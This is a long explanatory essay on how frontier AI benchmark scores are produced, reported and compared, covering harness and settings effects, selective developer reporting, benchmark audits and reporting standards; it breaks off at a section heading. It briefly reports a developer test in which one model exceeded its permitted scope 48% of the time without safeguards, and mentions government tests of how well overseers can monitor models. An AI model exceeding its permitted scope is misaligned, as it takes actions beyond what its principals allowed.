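# Measuring progress in frontier AI capabilities when developers' reporting is incomplete

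## What a capability score is and who produces it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text, answer exam questions, fix software and operate computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them, and together they release a new one every few weeks. People in the field mostly use benchmarks to judge how good a model is and whether it improves on the last one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model attempts the tasks, and the rule converts its answers into a number, usually a percentage, called its capability score.

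No central organization gives every model the same tests. Companies choose which benchmarks to report for their own models, outside evaluators test the models they can get access to, and companies keep some models entirely in-house. The public record is therefore incomplete, and anyone measuring how fast capabilities are growing has to estimate the missing results. Companies also write more of this record than they used to. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) argues from the 2025 launch announcements of 11 model builders that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main way to establish what models can do.

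### The parts of a score

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that companies often quote, contains 2,294 real tasks from 12 open-source projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). In a simplified example of such a task, a model receives a small program that averages a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty, along with a user's complaint, and has to write the fix.

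The guide *Understanding AI Benchmarks* expresses a score as f(model, settings, harness, scoring), and a change in any of the four can change the result, including whether the model passes.

"Model" here means one exact version. The version a company tests before launch may differ slightly from the one it sells under the same name.

Settings control how much the model reasons before answering, how random its choice of words is (the "temperature"), and how many tokens, or chunks of text, it may write. If the token limit cuts the model off halfway through the averaging fix, the task counts as failed, even if the next few lines would have been correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such cutoffs as the most direct way for a test to understate a model's capability.

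The harness is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and retry rules. One harness might let the model run the repaired program on an empty list, see that it still crashes, and try again, while another might accept the first answer. Elicitation is the field's term for the effort to get the best performance from a model and its harness.

The next step is to decide whether the fix is right. A program can do this by calling the function with various lists and checking what it returns. But given an empty list, which has no average, one fix might return zero and another might return "no value". Both stop the crash, yet a test written for one will reject the other. Human experts would notice that both work, but they are slow and expensive. A second AI model acting as judge is cheaper, but the score is only as reliable as that model's judgments. *Towards More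 Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same three methods and much the same trade-offs.

The choice of scoring method can matter a lot. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) scored the same answers from twelve models to questions on Indian financial regulation both by strict text matching and with a judge model. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is indistinguishable from no correlation with only twelve models. One model fell eight places even though its own score did not change. The paper covers a single narrow benchmark and does not establish whether the effect is as large elsewhere.

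The scoring rule also sets how many attempts count. Suppose a model repairs the averaging bug 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in three tries (pass@3) is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.6³, or about 22%. Companies quote both kinds of figure. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its single-attempt score on the same questions would be between 62.5% and about 91%, depending on how much the questions vary in difficulty.

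In the same launch, on 17 November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. The comparison used a scoring rule that gives partial credit. It ran Astra at an effort level called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum, which if anything favours Fable. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model took over. Depending on how Fable would have done on those nine, its score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 7.4-point range. The claim may well be true, but "Astra beats Fable by 5.5 points" omits that the comparison is between two particular configurations, scored on slightly different lists of tasks.

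Some published results are well documented. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from an independent testing company, gives the effort level, token limit and error margin for most scores, and the widest margin is 5.9 points either way. Most published results come with much less. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for the minimum information needed to rerun a test, such as the temperature and token limit, and found at least one item missing for 96.5% of the results they collected.

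### Who wrote the benchmark and who ran it

The phrase "third-party benchmark" often causes confusion. It means that an outside group wrote the tasks, but the company that built the model often runs the test. OpenAI, for example, says it ran GPT-6 Astra on "internal and third-party expert evaluations" and gives a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Outside groups also run benchmarks that developers wrote. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, includes HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI wrote.

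| | The model's developer ran it | Someone else ran it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer wrote it | OpenAI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPval v2, its own benchmark of professional projects | Artificial Analysis tests models on OpenAI's HealthBench |
| An outside group wrote it | OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench | The SWE-bench team tests current models on SWE-bench |

A score is developer-reported if the model's own developer ran the test and published the result, and independent if anyone else ran it, regardless of who wrote the tasks. Whoever writes the tasks decides what gets measured, but whoever runs the test has more effect on how complete the public record is, because they choose the settings and the harness and see the score before deciding whether to publish it.

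Some evaluations don't fit neatly into the table. *FLARE-AI* (2026) places a middle category, contracted evaluation, between in-house and fully independent work. Epoch AI (2026), a research non-profit that tracks AI progress, says in its review of 2025 that xAI and Google DeepMind paid it to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities, and that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch discloses these clients, and its results still count as independent in the sense used here, but the client relationship is relevant when judging them. Rival developers also produce results that count as independent. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources published after a model's release and found 20 in which a developer had scored competitors' models alongside its own. The study classes the competitors' scores as third-party,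 which is technically correct, although the developer doing the scoring has a stake in the comparison.

Independent results are less scarce overall than one might expect. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, which covers 5,816 models, the share of model-and-benchmark pairs with only a developer's report is 15.1% for agentic benchmarks (which test multi-step work with tools) and 12.5% for general ones. Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks in its capability index. It runs 13 itself, draws 32 from outside leaderboards, and takes developers' scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also finds developers' scores concentrated in the older tests, but some of its data come from Epoch, so it is not a separate confirmation.

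In Reuel and colleagues' data, only 1.8% of pairs have results from more than one party. A collection built from leaderboards and evaluation logs also provides little information about the case people care about most, when an outsider runs the newest closed model on the benchmarks in its launch post soon after launch. Those runs can come late or fail altogether. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when several organisations tried to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators would not submit their private questions because Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days.

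### How a number becomes public

Most people first see a new model's scores in the release announcement, which is a marketing document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post of September 2026, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, two tests that outside groups wrote. It also reports results from a test OpenAI built itself, which measures how often a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is very hard or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Readers have to know the field to tell which of these tests outside groups wrote.

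Developers usually publish a system card, a technical and safety report on the model, at launch. The card is the place to look for tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that cards differ widely in how they describe the role of outside testers and often omit details of method.

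Leaderboards are public rankings, normally kept by a benchmark's maintainers, and some accept submissions from developers or anyone else. Entry rules affect which models appear. SWE-bench restricts submissions, and *Understanding AI Benchmarks* gives this as the reason so many models are absent from its table. On Arena, people vote between two anonymous answers, and a new model enters the ranking only after enough votes. In late November 2026, the top entry in Arena's overall table was "Gemini 4 Carbon (High)", where "High" is an effort setting, with a rating of 1527 ± 10 from 4,255 votes, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Arena ratings measure what voters prefer, so they are a looser guide to capability than a test with right answers.

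Evaluators also publish results from their own runs without waiting for submissions. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* states that the company runs all of its evaluations itself and writes many of its benchmarks. Developers cite such results when they are favorable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* calls Artificial Analysis's index an independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite.

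Finally, there are government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An institute may publish its own report, or its findings may appear in the developer's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well overseers can monitor it. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) states, developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, so institutes and private evaluators both depend on them.

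Databases then copy scores from announcements and leaderboards, articles copy them from databases, and details are lost in the process. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems, to Artificial Analysis's run of MATH-500, one benchmark within the wider MATH family.

### State of the art as a maximum

The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score known at a given date. Written out, it is a maximum over a set:

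state of the art = max { score(s) : s is a system that someone has tested and reported }

The state of the art, meaning the highest published score, is a lower bound on the best score that existing systems could reach, where a "system" is a model with its settings and harness. Suppose model A has a published score of 62%, model B has 71%, and model C has none. The state of the art is 71%, and the true best is higher only if C would score above that. Adding a missing score can raise the maximum but never lower it, which is also why charts of the state of the art never go down. The same holds for a tested model at an effort level nobody has tried. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate the market for AI models and treat each company's published score as a running maximum of noisy measurements.

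Random error, by contrast, tends to push the top score up. If five models have identical ability and each is measured with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 2 points, the best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The state-of-the-art score can therefore overstate the ability of the best tested model while understating that of the best model in existence, and without error margins nobody can tell which effect is larger.

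A blank in the table is also weak evidence about the model. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores. Frontier models score above 90% on MMLU, and their makers have moved on to harder tests. The study adds that a company may skip a benchmark because of cost or because the result would be unflattering.

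A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them, as happened with MMLU. Saturation can come fast. By Epoch AI's count in January 2026, models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and eight months later OpenAI announced its 98% score. Some of that jump comes from corrections to the test, since Epoch puts the error rate of the original Tier 4 set at 40% and OpenAI's score is for the corrected version. The state of the art on a saturated benchmark is still a lower bound, but a useless one, because a much stronger model could score barely higher.

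A model can also score highly because it has seen the questions. If benchmark tasks leak into its training data (contamination), it can recall answers it could not have worked out. The usual defence is a held-out set of test questions, kept from developers so that they cannot train on them. Epoch holds out 20 of Tier 4's 50 original problems. New questions also guard against contamination. OpenAI worried that exposure to old software flaws might have contributed to Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, so it built a new version covering June to August 2026. But OpenAI both wrote and ran the new version, which made the test somewhat less independent.

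### Who relies on the numbers

When researchers use scores to measure trends, they exclude models with too few scores. Epoch AI, for example, leaves any model with fewer than four benchmark scores out of its index, so a strong model with three published results does not affect the measured pace of progress.

Governments need capability scores to regulate AI and to get early warning of dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and Epoch lists both the EU AI Office and the UK institute among the bodies it has advised. Dave and colleagues point out that regulators cannot observe capabilities directly and must rely on public signals, incident reports and news coverage. When a result is missing, regulators may learn of a dangerous ability from an incident when a test could have revealed it earlier.

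Missing scores also affect forecasters. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch that his team took its estimate of recent software progress from Epoch's index, so gaps in the scores carry over into predictions about later years. People also bet on benchmark results in prediction markets. These bets normally pay out based on published scores, so a forecaster who is right about the best existing model can still lose if nobody released its score.

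Buyers, from individual programmers to large companies, choose between models partly by their scores. When a score is missing, they have to run their own trials or trust the brand. It is less clear how much this hurts them. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed the same developers through an upgrade to Claude Fable 5 and found that its gains on coding benchmarks did not come with more finished code accepted into projects. Five other upgrades gave the same result. The paper's main guess is that the older model could already handle most of the work developers give it. If so, buyers most need a score on their own kind of work, which no company publishes.

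## What developers publish and what they leave out

When a company launches a model, it picks some benchmark scores for the announcement and puts others, mostly about safety, in the system card. It usually runs more tests than it reports. Outsiders cannot list the unpublished results, but researchers have counted the published ones, and their counts show which areas are reported least.

### Launch announcements

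Baack and colleagues recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 leading developers, seven Western and four Chinese, named in their 2025 launch announcements. The announcements covered 139 model releases and included 231 different benchmarks. For 27 of the releases, the developer named no benchmarks.

Developers report few of the same benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appear in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appear in only one release. Rarely used benchmarks account for much of these percentages, so the most used benchmarks are more informative about whether two models can be compared. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most used and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most used appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two releases picked at random would both report AIME 2025 about 22% of the time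 (0.468²) and both report the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time. These figures are rough because developers don't choose at random, but a reader who wants to compare two new models from their launch posts will often find very few results in common.

Developers' choices of benchmarks overlap somewhat more at the frontier. Only 35 of the 139 releases were closed models, whose developers sell access to the trained model but don't release it. Of the benchmarks named in closed-model announcements, 23.7% appeared in only one release, compared with 39.3% for models that anyone can download. The closed models also share a core set of benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), MMMU (college-level questions with images), AIME 2025 (math) and SWE-bench Verified (coding).

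Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators call it a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Someone comparing two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing different tests, or may miss that both companies ran the same test because they listed it under different categories.

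Companies also increasingly write the benchmarks. Across the whole collection, 43.9% of benchmark authors work in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures are 49.3% and 33.0%, and among those that Western developers used, the industry share is 64.5%. Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models, and 19 of these date from 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten benchmarks it had helped create.

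I would put more weight on the 36 than on the authorship percentages.

The percentages are based on individual authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of authors affects them more than one with three. The sample also covers only announcements from 2025, so it includes an older benchmark only if somebody still used it that year. Comparing old and new benchmarks is therefore a weak guide to how authorship has changed.

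The study's main limitation is that it covers announcements but not model cards (also called system cards). None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias or for resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Developers do run safety tests, but they report them in the cards. The study therefore describes how companies advertise capability, and a score missing from an announcement may still be public elsewhere.

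### The record as a whole

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards to combine test results from many sources. The system converts records from common testing software, copies public leaderboards and accepts contributions from volunteers. It then matches the different names that sources use for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It also attaches a description of each benchmark and checks every result for missing details and for other reports of the same score. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organizations.

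Of the collection's 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% have a score from only one party. This percentage can't be applied to frontier models alone, because the collection covers thousands of models, while the 11 developers in Baack and colleagues' study made 139 releases in all of 2025. Frontier-scale models are overrepresented in the collection relative to AI models in general, but most of its entries must still be minor models that few people would bother to test twice.

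The well-known models look quite different. GPT-5 has 213 results on 118 benchmarks from 19 organizations, and 87% of those results come from someone other than OpenAI. GPT-5 had been out for ten months when these results were counted, so they are of little use for judging what was available in its first weeks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 41% of the 401 models have results from at least two organizations.

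Errors in name matching may also inflate the 98.2% figure. When the researchers checked samples of 200 by hand, the system had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If the system treats one benchmark as two, it can count a pair with two reports as two pairs with one report each.

At least one of the settings needed to rerun a test is missing from 96.5% of results, and developers do worse than outsiders at recording them. For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders reported on, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may be published but missed in collection, such as a token limit that a developer gives in a footnote and that never reaches the database. A determined reader could probably recover more settings than these figures suggest.

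Reuel and colleagues also measure how often different parties disagree, counting a disagreement when scores differ by more than 5% of the benchmark's scale. They find disagreement in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, and in 51.9% (94) of 181 narrower groups, in which at least two organizations scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric.

The 181 groups can cover at most 181 of the 900 or so pairs, so for most pairs the parties have no matching metric to compare. The 7.2% figure counts those pairs as if they agreed. The 51.9% figure better measures how often two organizations get different scores when they measure the same thing, although it comes from a small sample and doesn't account for random error.

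### Safety reports

System cards contain much of what the announcements omit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how three developers reported their tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so reporting in the rest of the industry was probably worse.

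The three researchers scored the reports against STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests that they had helped write. It covers, for example, how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and how human experts do on the same questions. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and all three then settled any differences. They also invited the companies to object.

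Together, the reports satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but each individual report satisfied far fewer. OpenAI's best report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. No report gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

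Two of their examples show how an omission can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was better but gave no sense of whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had sat a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

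The other example concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models help with laboratory problems. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the group behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment. Still, anyone relying on the system card would have seen no progress from o1 to o3, even though scores rose nine points on the harder version.

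*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* covers many more reports in less depth. It grades the detail in 186 reports that developers issued at release, scoring each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. Part of the gap arises because a developer's report scored zero on any subject it omitted, whereas the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on those subjects.

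Declines in reporting over time are harder to dismiss. The average score for reporting on environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 models from the third quarter of 2025. The mix of developers changes from quarter to quarter, but reporting also declined within single companies. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. These declines show that developers sometimes stop publishing results they once published routinely, although neither example involves capability tests.

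### When a benchmark is dropped

Some series of capability scores also end. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench, was the fourth most popular benchmark among closed models in Baack and colleagues' ranking. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark no longer worked as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. They also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

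At least 82 problems, about 16% of the set, are faulty. A model could fail any of them despite writing sound code, or might pass by having memorized the expected answer. Once the leading models score above roughly 80%, either effect could explain a gap of a few points between them.

Replacing an old benchmark with a harder one is reasonable, but it makes progress difficult to track. Suppose a company's older model scored 80% on the old benchmark, and its new model has only a score of 45% on the replacement. Those two scores aren't enough to work out how much the company has improved. That requires running the old model on the new test or the new model on the old one, and the first option disappears once the company stops offering the old model. A chart of the best score on the old benchmark will also stay flat, which readers may mistake for a plateau in ability.

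The replacement may not last long either. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder coding benchmark, so anyone who had switched to it after February had to question its soundness too within five months. The simplest way to keep scores comparable over time is for developers to publish results on both the old and the new test for at least one model before they switch. These results can roughly link the two tests even if a benchmark is faulty.

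Much of the turnover in benchmarks happens without an audit or any announcement. Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 71.9% were no more than about three years old. Baack and colleagues class 12 tests as strategic planning, a kind of agentic test. All 12 came out in 2025, so no model launch before that year could have included them.

### Why developers stay silent

Developers rarely explain why a score is missing, and the evidence on their motives is uneven.

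There is good circumstantial evidence that developers leave out some benchmarks because their models have saturated them, and such omissions do little harm. MMLU is the most popular benchmark in announcements of fully open-source models but only the 35th most popular in announcements of closed ones. MATH, another old test, ranks 2nd for fully open-source models and 24th for closed ones. The strongest models are mostly closed, so this is the pattern one would expect if developers drop a test once their models have mastered it.

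Faulty tests are the best documented reason for dropping a benchmark in a single case, because OpenAI published its grounds for giving up on SWE-bench Verified, but they are a poor general explanation. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in Baack and colleagues' data came after the report. Developers evidently tolerate many errors in a test they want to use, so when one of them cites errors as its reason for dropping a benchmark, it is fair to ask why it dropped that particular benchmark at that time.

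Some evidence, mostly from smaller developers, suggests that cost limits what developers report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models. One at a non-profit mentioned a lack of research staff, and one at a company described how long it takes to design a test where no good one exists. But academic developers gave slightly more detail in their release reports than companies did (0.77 against 0.56 on average), which would be surprising if money were the main obstacle. Cost is an even weaker explanation when a frontier company skips a standard benchmark, since running one costs little compared with training the model.

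Publishing some results could also be dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold sample questions to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, and elicitation details to avoid helping attackers or rivals. Their conjecture is sensible, and some forecasters have expected companies to hide cyber results. But these concerns explain only some of the omissions. OpenAI has published biological test questions with the sensitive parts removed, so a company can often share something. Safety also cannot be the reason for leaving out human experts' scores that were already public.

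The remaining motive is to avoid an unfavourable comparison, which is the motive people suspect most and the hardest to demonstrate. The closest thing to direct testimony comes from the interviews. One company developer, asked about environmental reporting, said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." These statements are frank, but they come from a handful of people talking about social-impact tests. Developers may treat capability scores differently, since those scores help to sell the product.

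The evidence that developers report capability benchmarks selectively is only suggestive. The 146 benchmarks with a single user could reflect companies picking tests that suit them, or companies building different products and trying out new tests. A better check would be to have outsiders run the benchmarks a developer left out and see whether its model does worse against rivals on those than on the ones the developer chose. That is difficult soon after a launch because so few model-benchmark pairs have been scored by more than one party.

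The motive deserves attention even without proof, because selective publication can mislead even when every published number is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the gap between them on any one benchmark varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the five where its model compares best, the model will appear to lead by about 2.2 points on average. Rerunning the five published tests may confirm that lead.

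### Two proposed remedies

STREAM is a checklist that aims to improve how developers report their tests. It sets a minimum and a standard for full credit on each item, so a developer can see what is missing before it publishes. Many improvements, such as stating the number of questions or copying the experts' scores from the benchmark's paper, need no new testing. If details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an outside party, which then vouches publicly that the testing followed good practice.

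People at frontier companies were among those who advised on STREAM, but this does not mean the companies have adopted it. The comparison by Reed and colleagues cannot show whether they have, because all three reports came out before the checklist did. The next step is to score newer reports in the same way and compare them with this baseline. The researchers' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. Some companies partly met the checklist before it came out. Anthropic, for instance, published a threshold for each of its benchmarks, though it did not explain what combination of results would have changed its verdict.

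Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, addresses the scattered formats with a shared format for evaluation results and a public repository to hold them. It also supplies the test-run records behind Evaluation Cards. One record covers the company Writer's run of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond. It lists the score (84.3%), the testing software and its version, and the exact copy of the questions used, and it identifies Writer as a third party. The format also has fields for settings such as temperature and the token limit. If everyone filled in such records, a program could find the comparable scores without anyone searching through footnotes.

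So far the repository has grown mainly because people other than the developers file the records. Its 30 organizations include some whose leaderboards the maintainers copied, so the number doesn't show how many have adopted the format. The blank settings in developers' records are a better measure, and they suggest that frontier companies have hardly adopted it. Evaluation Cards also offers an optional field for marking a benchmark as deprecated or superseded, which readers would need after an audit like OpenAI's, but in June 2026 the field was blank for every benchmark in the collection.

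Wider adoption of either STREAM or Every Eval Ever would make published results easier to interpret and compare. But STREAM applies only to evaluations a developer decides to report, and Every Eval Ever can hold only results that somebody has released. Tests that a company runs and keeps to itself will stay hidden unless the law requires disclosure or outsiders get to run the tests themselves.

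## Why two scores on the same benchmark disagree

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The foundation ran both tests itself, and they differed mainly in the harness.

A gap that wide with one main cause is unusual. Published scores more often differ by a few points because of several factors whose effects don't simply add up.

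### What the harness lets a model remember

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. A model has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it, and it scores higher the fewer actions it takes compared with human players. A game can take hundreds of moves, so the model's score depends heavily on how much it remembers.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deletes the model's private reasoning after every action and also drops the oldest messages once the record of the game passes 175,000 characters. If a model works out on move 40 that a switch rotates a bridge but doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on move 41. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from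 one move to the next. It also summarizes old messages instead of dropping them, which developers call compaction.

ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Harness | none | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

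With the Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points above its best Standard score, at a lower cost (about $23,500 versus $26,100).

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

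OpenAI argued against the Standard harness in July, before Astra came out. It said that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so a test that deletes the reasoning doesn't measure the product. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

Both positions are reasonable, but a table that mixes scores from both harnesses can mislead. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it ran Astra on its own harness with two changed settings, but doesn't say that the other models ran without them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage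 repeated the mixed comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%. TNW also mentions that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. It gives no details of that run, but if the claim holds, much of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table comes from the harness.

The 62.7% score is the one to quote when comparing companies. The 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI sells. It is also the state of the art, since that term covers a model together with its harness. ARC Prize has said it will list both kinds of score, clearly labelled, which should settle most of the dispute once rival models have Adapter scores too.

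### Reasoning effort and limits

On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranges over 45 points depending on effort, and it does worse at "low" than at "none". On the Adapter, the range is about 3 points. Readers can't apply a fixed correction for effort, because its effect depends on the rest of the setup.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published score was 99.9%. Both are ARC Prize's Adapter results, the first at max effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI's launch post says that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI probably switched to the better of two existing results without rerunning the benchmark.

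Limits on time or turns also affect scores. OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench stops a model after 300 turns. Sol scored 5.5% under that limit and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. OpenAI published the 5.5% figure, replaced it with 11.5%, and later went back to 5.5% with a footnote. It attributes the lower score to the turn limit, but it also told Forlini that the higher-scoring run used a reasoning level not available to Sol customers. The test has only 20 vulnerabilities, so the gap between the two scores amounts to little more than one vulnerability.

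Allowing a model more steps doesn't always raise its score. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 scored about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

### Several attempts

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what compiled software does without seeing the source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of its tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra therefore leads by 32.1 points with one attempt and 30.5 with four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would give a lead of 43.3 points.

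Readers can't convert between single-attempt and four-attempt scores. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task, it would solve about 96% of them at least once in four independent attempts. The actual figure of 68.7% means that Sol has almost no chance on many tasks, so extra attempts at those add little to its score.

The problem is harder to see when a developer repeats the whole test. According to the leaderboard tracker Steel.dev, Google's OSWorld 2.0 score for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, while Anthropic's score for Opus 5 is an average of five. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will be about 1.7 points above its average.

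Forlini found that several numbers in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and is now back at 87.8%. The test has fewer than 50 problems, so a ten-point swing is only four or five problems. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that doing so helps its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was less surprised, since the model version, harness and grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. The edits themselves don't show that OpenAI was fishing for good results, since several numbers returned to their original values and two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up. Chen suggested that companies say what changed in the test whenever they revise a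 score, which would let readers judge the revision for themselves.

### Full marks or partial credit

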